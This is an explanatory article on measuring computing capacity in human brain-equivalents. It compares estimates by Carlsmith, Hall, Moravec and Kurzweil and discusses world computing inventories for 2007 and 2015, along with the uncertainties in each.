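# Human Brain Equivalents and Other Units for Measuring Total Computing Capacity

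## What it means to measure computing power in human brains

A brain-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity: as much arithmetic per second as a forecaster assigns to one human brain. Forecasters use it to state the capacity of a machine, a country or the whole world as a number that people can picture. The calculation is a single division:

number of brain-equivalents = total FLOP/s ÷ brain estimate

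The speed of computer arithmetic is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and the brain estimate is the number of FLOP/s assigned to one human brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) judged that 10^15 FLOP/s, or a thousand trillion operations per second, is more likely than not enough to match what a human brain can do. Using that estimate, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, amounts to about 400 brain-equivalents. Using 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible, it amounts to about 4.

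Forecasters turned to the brain to estimate how much computing a machine would need for human cognitive tasks, because it is the only physical system known to perform the full range of them. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast when computer hardware would catch up with the brain. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020) sets out a basic objection to this approach, which is that hardware does nothing without software, and the right software might be very hard to create. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this and had further arguments. Later work at Open Philanthropy started from the objection. Training a system turns computation and data into software that nobody could write by hand, so Ajeya Cotra used brain estimates to forecast when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system.

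*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that computing is probably the easiest input to AI progress to quantify. But the numbers run to twenty digits or more, and most readers have no feeling for them, which is another, simpler reason to measure computing power in human brains.

### Counting the operations

A computer stores a floating-point number as some significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. The totals differ so much that people compare them by orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. So 10^17 is two orders of magnitude above 10^15, or a hundred times as much.

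The amount of work in a FLOP varies, though, and much depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, so a chart that always shows each chip's throughput at its lowest precision can rise about eightfold from the change in format alone.

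US export controls adjust for precision with a measure called Total Processing Performance. Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, describe it as a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits scores 16,000 either way. Brain estimates usually don't specify a bit length, so there is no obvious precision at which to count a chip's operations for the comparison.

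A chip's peak capacity also differs from its sustained capacity. Datasheets list the peak, which the chip could reach only on a perfectly balanced workload. Sustained capacity is what the chip achieves on real work, and Shafiq and Biewer put it at 35–50% of peak for well-optimised AI workloads and as low as 10–20% for others. Meta reported 38–43% when it trained its Llama 3.1 405B model. Chips fall short of their peak partly because their arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data.

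If one brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, a company with 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits has 100,000 brain-equivalents. That peak is about the rating that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives Nvidia's H100, the chip used to define a rival unit, the H100 equivalent. Using the chips' 8-bit peak instead raises the count to 200,000. If the chips reach only 40% of their 16-bit peak, the count is 40,000, and at 15% it is 15,000. The highest of these counts is about thirteen times the lowest, although all of them use the same estimate for the brain.

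Sustained capacity looks like the better match for Carlsmith's figure, because he assumes a computer with enough memory and fast enough connections to make full use of its arithmetic units, which a chip running at 40% of peak does not do. Still, a factor of thirteen is small next to the uncertainty in the brain estimate, where the plausible range alone spans a factor of 10,000. The difference matters more for measuring growth, because the brain estimate cancels out. If capacity triples in FLOP/s, it also triples in brains, whatever FLOP/s figure is used for a brain. But switching from 16-bit to 8-bit figures halfway through the series would distort the measured growth.

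Arithmetic is also only part of what a computer does. Carlsmith compares the brain with Nvidia's V100, an older chip with a peak of about 10^14 FLOP/s, or a tenth of a brain if the brain performs 10^15. The chip has far less memory than the brain. If each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the connections between nerve cells) stores about one byte, matching them takes roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. But the chip moves data 10 times as fast as the brain over short distances and 300 times as fast over long ones, according to rough estimates by Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, which Carlsmith had not vetted. If these estimates are anywhere near right, the same chip equals a tenth of a brain by arithmetic, a ten-thousandth by memory, or 300 brains by the speed at which it moves data over long distances.

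This problem affects current chips too. In November 2026, Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*, included an estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that includes memory and communication between chips. A count of brains based on FLOP/s would have shown only the slower growth.

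### Rates and amounts

FLOP/s is a rate, and FLOP on its own is an amount. *Transformative AI and Compute* likens the number of operations in a task to a distance: how long the trip takes depends on the vehicle. Counts in brains need the same distinction. A machine has a capacity in brain-equivalents. A finished piece of work, such as training a model, has a size in brain-years, where one brain-year is the computation that one brain-equivalent does by running for a year. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain:

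1 brain-year = 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 3.15 × 10^22 FLOP

The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This estimate dates from 2025, and newer models may well have used more. Dividing it by the number of FLOP in one brain-year gives about 16,000 brain-years.

Training Grok 4 took as much computation as 16,000 brain-equivalents would perform in a year, 64,000 in three months, or 500 in about 32 years. It would be a mistake to say that training took 16,000 brains, because the total doesn't specify how many brain-equivalents ran or for how long. If the estimate counts operations the chips actually performed, it doesn't depend on their peak capacity.

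Confusing the two also hides the difference between running a system and training it. One of Carlsmith's examples is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A machine just fast enough to classify ten pictures a second would need more than three years to repeat the training. So a stock of chips that could run a million brain-like systems may still be far too small to train the first one in a reasonable time.

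Both kinds of count are inversely proportional to the brain estimate, so multiplying the estimate by a hundred divides the count by a hundred. The table applies four values from Carlsmith's work to the two examples.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Its place in Carlsmith's work | Fugaku, in brain-equivalents | Grok 4's training, in brain-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | bottom of the range he finds plausible | 40,000 | 1.6 million |
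| 10^15 | more likely than not enough | 400 | 16,000 |
| 10^17 | top of the range he finds plausible | 4 | 160 |
| 10^21 | less than a 10% chance that the task needs more | 0.0004 | 0.016 (about six days) |

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Carlsmith declines to call his figure the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s, and he explains why using the analogy of a bridge. Someone who knows of a steel bridge can work out how many bricks would be enough to build another bridge that does the same job. But nobody can say how many bricks are *equivalent* to the steel bridge until the person asking specifies what they want to know. People asking about brains have wanted to know at least three different things.

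Some people measure the brain's computing power by counting elementary events, usually spikes through synapses. Each is an electrical impulse from a nerve cell arriving at one of its connections. Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 firings per cell per second, which gives about 10^13 to 10^15 such events per second. Ralph Merkle, writing in 1989, assumed ten impulses a second and got 10^16. The count doesn't determine how many FLOP each event is worth; Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100. It is also unclear whether spikes are the right level at which to count. Budgeting FLOP for every transistor in a V100 would give many more FLOP/s than the 10^14 the chip actually performs, and the same method could overestimate brains too.

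Others mean enough computing to simulate a brain, and the amount depends almost entirely on the level of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces figures from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom: 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the cells' electrical behaviour and 10^25 for their metabolism. Sandberg and Bostrom's full set of estimates, as Carlsmith reports them, runs from 10^15 to 10^43, the highest being for the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Much of this spread comes from not specifying what the simulation is for. A simulation used to develop drugs has to include the brain's chemistry, which is probably unnecessary if the machine only has to give the right answers.

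The remaining meaning is enough computing to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, whether or not anyone has that software. Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 uses this meaning. He defines a task by its inputs and outputs, for example reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour, so the estimate does not cover consciousness or moral standing. The figure is an amount of computing that is probably sufficient, and the true minimum could be much lower. Dividing by a figure larger than necessary gives too few brains, so on this meaning the count tends to understate what the hardware could do in principle.

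These meanings can give very different answers for the same machine. Suppose an engineer fills a hall with 10^15 multipliers, each of which multiplies the same two numbers once a second and discards the result. The multipliers are not connected, and the hall has no memory. The hall performs 10^15 elementary events per second, which matches the top of Carlsmith's count for the brain, so by that standard it is one brain-equivalent. Yet it cannot recognise a face or add up a bill, and better software would not help, because the multipliers cannot pass results to one another. The mismatch also runs in the other direction, since a person needs a great many spikes to multiply two 32-bit numbers mentally, while a computer needs one FLOP.

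### Four tests for a unit

Any unit for total computing capacity raises similar problems, so it helps to have tests for comparing units. One test is whether the unit stays fixed over time. The human brain has not changed since Moravec wrote, but estimates of its computing power have not stayed fixed. Published counts based on spikes through synapses range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, and they use different definitions of an operation. Two forecasts in "brains" can therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 even if they assume the same hardware.

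It also matters whether people agree on how to convert into a unit. They largely agreed for FLOP/s while most AI chips had similar designs. Shafiq and Biewer argue that this agreement is weakening because some newer chips, such as one from FuriosaAI, are built around a different basic operation that does more work for each FLOP on the datasheet. Converting into brains requires agreement on all of that, plus the estimate of a brain's computing power and the meaning of "equivalent".

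A good unit also corresponds to something the reader understands. The brain does this very well, which is probably most of its appeal. But the unit can be misleading, because people take a brain to mean somebody who can talk, learn and hold down a job, while a brain-equivalent is only an amount of arithmetic per second.

Last, the numbers should stay readable at the scales in question. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 10^22 FLOP/s is ten million brains, about the population of a very large city, but 10^40 FLOP/s is 10^25 brains, which is no easier to picture than the original number.

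## Hall's human-equivalent processing power: three standards for one unit

In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall called the brain-equivalent "human-equivalent processing power", or HEPP. Hall is a computer scientist who, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, served as president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with nanotechnology and other future technologies. In 2009 he reprinted the book's passage on HEPPs, with a comment on his own forecast, in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power*.

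Hall found such large numbers easier to handle as logarithms, so he rated every brain and machine by the exponent of ten in its operations per second. A machine at 10^11 rates 11, and each extra point means ten times the speed. On this scale the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, rates 3.7, a classic Macintosh 5.5 and a top-end PC of 2007 about 11. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue rates 12.5, though only at chess. A person doing sums with pencil and paper rates about −2, or one operation every hundred seconds.

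His rating for the brain has nothing to do with that kind of arithmetic. It counts spikes through synapses, at one operation each:

11 (neurons) + 4 (connections per neuron) + 2 (firings per second) = 17

In ordinary numbers, Hall assumed 100 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, firing 100 times a second. All three inputs are upper limits, and Hall pointed out that people don't run their brains at full capacity any more than their other organs, so he subtracted 1 from the total of 17 and used 16. He gave no calculation for the deduction, and it may well be too small. Carlsmith's firing rates of 0.1 to 1 a second would give a total of 14 to 15 before any deduction.

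### Three assumptions about software

Hall called a rating of 16 a Kurzweil HEPP, 13.5 a Moravec HEPP, and 11 a Minsky HEPP, after Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He kept all three because a single figure would have hidden the men's disagreement about software. On Hall's reading, Kurzweil assumed that engineers would have to simulate the brain's circuits neuron by neuron, so his figure is a conservative baseline. Moravec thought that the brain does many things inefficiently and that better algorithms could do them with less processing power. Minsky thought that existing computers were fast enough.

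| Standard | Rating | Operations per second | Task left for programmers | Year when the price of a 2007 top-end PC buys one | Fugaku, in HEPPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 16 | 10^16 | simulate the brain's neurons | 2027 | 40 |
| Moravec | 13.5 | 3 × 10^13 | write efficient programs for the same functions | 2017 | 13,000 |
| Minsky | 11 | 10^11 | find the right program for existing computers | 2007 | 4 million |

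The years follow from Hall's version of Moore's law, in which computers gain 2.5 points a decade at the same price. A Kurzweil HEPP is 100,000 times a Minsky HEPP, a difference of 5 points, which takes 20 years to gain.

So a choice that changes the count of brains by a factor of 100,000 shifts the forecast by only two decades, which made forecasters fairly relaxed about the brain estimate. Kurzweil wrote in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years.

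But the argument needs fast growth. Hall's rate means a doubling about every 14 months, and recent measurements show slower growth. In *Chip performance per dollar*, Epoch AI measured growth of about 49% a year for AI chips from 2023 to 2025, or 1.7 points a decade. Epoch AI also lists older estimates of 1.3 and 0.7 points a decade in *Trends in GPU price-performance*. Closing the gap between Minsky's standard and Kurzweil's would take 29 years at 1.7 points a decade, 38 years at 1.3 and more than 70 years at 0.7.

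### Moravec's retina

Moravec, who worked on robot vision, based his estimate on how much computing a robot needs to do what a known piece of nervous tissue does. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) compared human sight with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. He estimated that the visual system carries out 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole picture of a million points. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He also compared how many different states each could reach in a second, and again found a gap of about a million. A PDP-10 executed roughly a million instructions per second, so a million PDP-10s would execute about 10^12 instructions per second.

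His best-known version uses the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, which processes images before it passes them to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took the retina's output to be a million detections of edges or motion per image, at ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

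The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10^14 instructions per second, or 1,000 for each neuron. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that imitate what a group of a thousand neurons does together. Hall's rating of 16 allows 100,000 operations per second for each neuron, and this larger allowance accounts for most of the difference between the standards.

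Multiplying by size is the weak step, because it treats the whole brain as if it were retina. In another post, the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, Hall noted that the retina is probably highly optimised for its job and does not learn, and that much of the brain, unlike the retina, is wiring. He still thought 10^14 was a reasonable upper bound and guessed that the true requirement was between 10^13 and 10^14. That agrees with the rating of 13.5 in his book, which is the average of the ratings of 13 and 14 in Moravec's books.

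Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. At chess, the machine was equivalent to a computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but no independent evidence supports that fraction. If Kasparov's efficiency was one part in 3,000, the same match implies a figure of about 10^16 for the brain, which is Kurzweil's standard.

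### Kurzweil's charts and Minsky's low estimate

Kurzweil worked upwards from the neuron, as Hall did. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16, a rating of 16.3. He then charted the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in each year, using 49 machines from the twentieth century. In Hall's ratings, his fitted curve is:

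rating for $1,000 = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The exponent itself grows exponentially, so the line bends upwards even on a logarithmic chart. The exponent is 9.4 for 2000, 16.0 for 2023 and 26.2 for 2049. Kurzweil therefore expected $1,000 to buy one human brain around 2023 and the whole human race, which he took as ten billion brains, around 2049. One cent would buy a brain around 2037 and the human race around 2059. Going from one brain to ten billion raises the exponent by 10, which takes 26 years on his curve and would take 40 at Hall's steady rate.

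In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used similar counts to date the singularity, his term for a profound and disruptive change in human capability. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines add 10^26 calculations per second, his figure for all living people. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when a year's production is a billion times that. AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be the equivalent of a billion human races rather than one. Counting in brains makes both milestones easy to picture, but it gives no reason to expect anything in particular to happen at either.

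Minsky's standard is not based on a calculation. Hall wrote that Minsky kept insisting that present-day computers were adequate, so for simplicity Hall assigned him the top-end PC of 2007. Minsky (1996) had already held, in *Smart Machines*, that computers were powerful enough to simulate artificial minds, provided that somebody could describe such minds clearly enough to program them. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a personal computer executed 30 million instructions per second in 1995 and over 100 million in 1997. If Minsky meant machines like these, a brain equals about 8 points in 1996 and 11 points in 2007 by his standard. He may have been thinking of bigger computers, but a standard that means "whatever we have now" would still rise as hardware improves. His view makes more sense as a claim that hardware is not the obstacle.

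### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* put the requirement at 10^13, and commenters on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) quote the book's dates. Elhefnawy (2022), in *How Powerful Would a Genuinely Thinking Computer Have to Be?*, compared actual supercomputers with Kurzweil's figure.

| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Expected | Outcome |
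|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | about 10^12 | $1 million | late 1980s | in 1990, $1 million bought about 10^9 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 | met: by 2007 a $30 million Blue Gene exceeded 10^14 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 home computer | before 2030 | on course: price trends since 2009 give 2020 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | supercomputer | by 2010 | slightly late: Japan's K computer reached half of this in November 2011 |
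| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | around 2023 | missed |
| Hall, 2007 | 3 × 10^13 | $1,000 | around 2020 | roughly right: price trends since 2009 give 2016 to 2022 |

Moravec's estimate rose about tenfold from each forecast to the next. At Hall's rate, every such rise postpones the date by four years.

Hall's forecast of a $1,000 HEPP in 2020 was about right for the chips but early for a complete computer. It looked too cautious in 2009, when Hall wrote that he had not reckoned with graphics chips. These then offered a couple of trillion FLOP/s for about $500 and so put a Moravec-scale machine within a hobbyist's reach. At that price, the graphics cards for one Moravec HEPP cost about $8,000. A keen hobbyist could perhaps afford that, but it is eight times the forecast price and excludes the rest of the computer. In his *Early retirement* post, Hall priced complete systems, with memory,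 disks and communications, at about $2,500 per trillion operations per second, or nearly $80,000 per Moravec HEPP. If prices fell from there at the two older rates that Epoch AI lists, 1.3 and 0.7 points a decade, the cards for one HEPP would reach $1,000 between 2016 and 2022, and a complete system would do so between 2024 and 2037.

Kurzweil's forecast of a $1,000 brain was more clearly wrong. It takes twenty H100s to reach 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so each would have had to cost $50 for the forecast to hold. His projections assumed a specialised kind of calculation for neural networks, at least a hundred times less expensive than the conventional kind. But the H100's 16-bit rating is already its speed at the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use, so a further discount would probably count the same advantage twice.

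### Hardware before software

Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". Hall (2006), in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, calculated that a million dollars could already buy the computing power for Moravec's kind of AI, and added, "We only need to know how to program it." In *Early retirement* he expected affordable hardware by 2020 and the software by 2029 at the latest. He also raised the possibility of an overhang, in which somebody discovers how to build AI after the hardware to run it has become cheap and plentiful.

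Dozens of supercomputers had overtaken the K computer by November 2021, and Fugaku ran at more than forty times its speed, but still nobody had a program that could turn one of them into a human mind. This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because hardly anyone tried. As Elhefnawy points out, the owners of these machines used them to simulate the climate or break codes, and AI researchers rarely got access. Moravec had expected this. He asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available, so he and Hall watched the $1,000 price instead.

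Even the $1,000 price gives a date only for running a brain-sized program, and training one takes far more computation. A machine with one Moravec HEPP would need about 500,000 years to repeat the training of Grok 4. Moravec saw the distinction in 1998, when he imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's computer, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot. A thousandfold increase is 3 points, which would take 12 years at Hall's rate on a fixed budget.

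Things have turned out rather like Moravec's factory. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the performance of frontier AI becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Some fifteen years after Hall found the hardware affordable, a hobbyist's graphics card now runs very capable software that developers trained on much larger machines. No one could have predicted that delay from the HEPP per $1,000 under any of the three standards, because it does not measure how long the programming would take or how much computing the programmers would need.

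### The case for watching hardware

Yudkowsky attacked all attempts to predict when AI will arrive by comparing it with biology, which he called "The Trick That Never Works" in his subtitle. Several people defended Moravec in the comments. The writer known as gwern argued that Moravec had predicted only that hardware would be cheap enough in the 2020s for serious research to start. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, found a bolder claim in *Mind Children*, that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years. That deadline is 2038, so it has not passed either.

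Moravec's positive argument is that AI improved when researchers got faster machines. By his account, the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because spending per machine fell as fast as the price of computing. AI made little progress in that period. After 1990 the power doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles along roads. He reported that a million instructions per second were enough to track a white line, and a hundred million were enough to follow a road.

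In an exchange published with the paper, Hanson and Moravec (1998) disputed how far this generalises. The economist Robin Hanson observed that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because these fields seemed to depend on computing power. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on the amount of knowledge in a program, where faster chips might not help. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of knowledge. Hanson also asked why nobody had simply given a few researchers supercomputers. Part of the answer was that AI laboratories could not afford them, and the special machines they did get were disappointing. In 1992, Moravec had tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication delays limited it to about 40 million instructions per second,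 while his desktop computer ran at 20 million. A HEPP rating based only on the machine's processors would have greatly overstated its performance.

Carl Shulman, who also commented on Yudkowsky's essay, defended the view more generally. He argued that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI and research labour by only a few, so computing probably accounts for more of the progress. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that the two are so easy to separate. She asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with the language model GPT-3 with any amount of computing power.

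Paul Christiano tried to separate the contributions of hardware and software to computer chess, using experiments that ran old and new programs on different amounts of hardware. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computing, and with modern hardware for well under a thousandth. But software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could not play that well on any practical amount of hardware.

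## The world's computers counted in brains, 2007 and 2015

Hall, Moravec and Kurzweil mostly asked when a single buyer could afford hardware equal to one brain. All the world's computers can also be counted in brains, by dividing their total capacity by that of one brain. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated the total for 2007 by counting devices, and AI Impacts estimated it for 2015 from spending on hardware.

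### An inventory of devices

Hilbert and López (2011) estimated in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. They defined a general-purpose computer as one whose user decides what to do with it, so they included games consoles and pocket calculators as well as PCs.

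The arithmetic is simple, although the data collection was not, and took about 300 sources for computing alone. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, describe the sum:

world capacity = total, over all types of device, of (number of devices × performance of each)

PCs made up 66% of the 2007 total, games consoles 25%, mobile phones and handheld organisers 6%, servers and mainframes 3%, and supercomputers 0.3%. In 1986, pocket calculators had done 41% of the computing, according to Popular Science's *All the Digital Data In the World*.

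Most of the world's computing capacity was in what Hilbert and López called application-specific computers, which do one job inside another device. These include the signal processors in modems, the microcontrollers in cars and microwave ovens, and the graphics processors that draw images on a screen. Graphics processors had been the largest group since the mid-1990s. Adding application-specific computers raises the 2007 total to about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second, of which general-purpose computers account for 3%. Including them therefore raises the count in brains by a factor of thirty, whatever estimate is used for a single brain.

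### One brain or sixty-four

Popular Science quotes Hilbert and López's 2011 paper as putting the total for general-purpose computers "in the same ballpark area" as one brain's maximum number of nerve impulses per second. Their web page about the paper is more exact, equating the 2007 total with the maximum for 64 people and the 1999 total with the maximum for one. Dividing the 2007 total, 6.4 × 10^18, by 64 gives their figure for one brain, 10^17 impulses per second.

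The two numbers are nearly two orders of magnitude apart, so "ballpark" is a loose description. USC Annenberg's announcement, *Ph.D. student calculates how much information is in the world*, wrongly called them the same order of magnitude. Popular Science's headline equated all the world's digital data with one brain, although the comparison was about processing, not stored data.

The figure of 10^17 is also too high to be an ordinary count of nerve impulses. Hall got the same total, before his deduction, by counting each impulse once at every synapse it reaches. According to *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on the limits of human information processing, Nick Bostrom also based his maximum of about 10^17 operations per second on the number of synapses. Hilbert and López's figure probably has the same origin. Counting each impulse only once would divide the brain figure by 10,000, Hall's number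 of connections per neuron, and the computers of 2007 would equal 640,000 brains.

Even if the number of impulses is right, it is hard to say how many of them equal one instruction. An instruction makes a processor do something exact, such as add or compare two numbers. An impulse arriving at a synapse makes the receiving cell slightly more or less likely to fire, by an amount that depends on the synapse. In *Brain limits*, Merkle (1989) judged that neither instructions nor FLOP seemed quite appropriate for the brain and suggested counting synapse operations. But computers have no synapses, so that unit is hard to apply to them. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) calls assigning a FLOP/s figure to nervous systems "at least not trivial, or at worst a mismeasurement".

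Hilbert and López's unit, the instruction, is also rather loose. They rated machines by their speed on Dhrystone 1.1, a standard test program, and converted the FLOP/s ratings of graphics processors into the same unit. In the second part of their 2012 article, they explain that they chose this measure because most records from the 1980s and 1990s used it, and they claim no theoretical advantage for it.

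They get 64 brains by equating one instruction with one impulse at one synapse. If each impulse takes 1 to 100 FLOP, as Carlsmith allows, and a FLOP is roughly one instruction, the count falls between 64 and 0.64, which happens to include the "one brain" of the press coverage. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second needs no conversion and gives 64,000 brains.

The comparison also uses maximums for both computers and brains. Hilbert and López estimated that people used only 6–9% of the installed capacity of general-purpose computers, and even this counts every minute at the keyboard as full-speed computing. Naik (2014) reports that Kurzweil guessed 0.1–1% for home computers. At 6–9%, the 64 brains fall to between four and six. But brains don't run at their maximum either. If a working brain performs 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, as Carlsmith estimates, the computer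 capacity actually used equals between 400 and 58,000 brains.

Hilbert and López added the brain comparison to help readers picture a large number, alongside comparisons with the abacus and the number of bacteria on Earth. Nothing else in their work depends on it, so none of this weakens the inventory.

### Counting money

By 2014 the inventory was seven years old, so Vipul Naik extrapolated it in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He guessed that the world's computers would perform 10^22 to 10^24 operations per second if they all ran at full capacity. The lower figure is about what the 2007 total would reach if it grew 85% a year, the long-term rate he reported for application-specific computers.

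AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* rejects this estimate because the hardware would have cost too much. The cheapest hardware it knew of in April 2015 cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s. If hardware lasts three years, that is $1 a year per billion FLOP/s, so maintaining even 10^22 FLOP/s would cost $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output. Grace (2016), who wrote up the research for AI Impacts, made the same point using wealth. Adjusted for growth since 2014, Naik's range implied hardware worth $10^14 to $10^16, while the world's total wealth was about $2.5 × 10^14.

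AI Impacts then used prices and spending to make its own estimate:

hardware bought in 2015 = $300–1,500 billion ÷ $3 per billion FLOP/s = 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s

hardware in use = 3 years × the amount bought in 2015 = 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The spending range is wide because the market data were inconsistent. Figures from the data company Statista, for instance, rose from $418 billion for 2012 to $987 billion for 2013, and AI Impacts could not explain the jump. Multiplying by three also overstates the total if purchases are growing, and the faster they grow, the larger the overstatement. If the capacity bought each year rises by 25%, the last three years' purchases add up to 2.4 times the latest year's. If it rises by 86%, they add up to only 1.8 times.

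For reasons like these, AI Impacts lowered the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It then raised the bottom to 2 × 10^20, because Hilbert and López had found that the world had that much computing power in 2007, and the total was unlikely to have fallen since. The final range for the end of 2015 is 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts' 2015 price of $3 per billion FLOP/s looks high. The graphics cards that Hall priced in 2009 cost $0.25 per billion FLOP/s, and the $3 is closer to his $2.50 for a complete system. At $0.25, the same spending buys twelve times as much computing capacity, and the total becomes 3.6 × 10^21 to 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Naik's lower figure would then cost about 1% of world output a year, which is not absurd. Much of the world's hardware budget goes on phones, disks and screens, so $0.25 is probably too low, but the case against Naik still depends heavily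 on the price.

AI Impacts published the page in February 2016 and last updated it in April 2020. A notice at the top now marks the page as out of date and possibly inaccurate even for 2015, without specifying what might be wrong. It refers readers to a newer analysis of the chips used for AI.

Errors in numbers of this size are easy to miss. In a comment under the page, one reader estimated the world's capacity in November 2021 at 1.5 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is less than AI Impacts' figure for 2015. The reader had assumed a few trillion FLOP/s per personal computer but entered a few billion. Correcting this gives about 10^22 FLOP/s for personal computers alone.

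### From 50 million brains to a fraction of one

AI Impacts converted its total into brains using 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, the median of the published estimates it collected, which ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s. This gives 200 to 1,500 brains. Using every computer on Earth to run minds as efficient as human ones would have increased the number of minds by at most 0.00002%.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Where it comes from | Brains, if the world has 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | Brains, if it has 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
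|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | lowest that AI Impacts used | 7 million | 50 million |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 200,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10^17 | Hilbert and López's maximum | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| 10^18 | median that AI Impacts used | 200 | 1,500 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 10^25 | highest that AI Impacts used | 0.00002 | 0.00015 |

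The count varies by a factor of 7.5 across a row, but by a factor of more than 300 billion down a column. Better data on hardware spending would therefore have barely narrowed the range, and even the twelvefold difference in price is minor by comparison.

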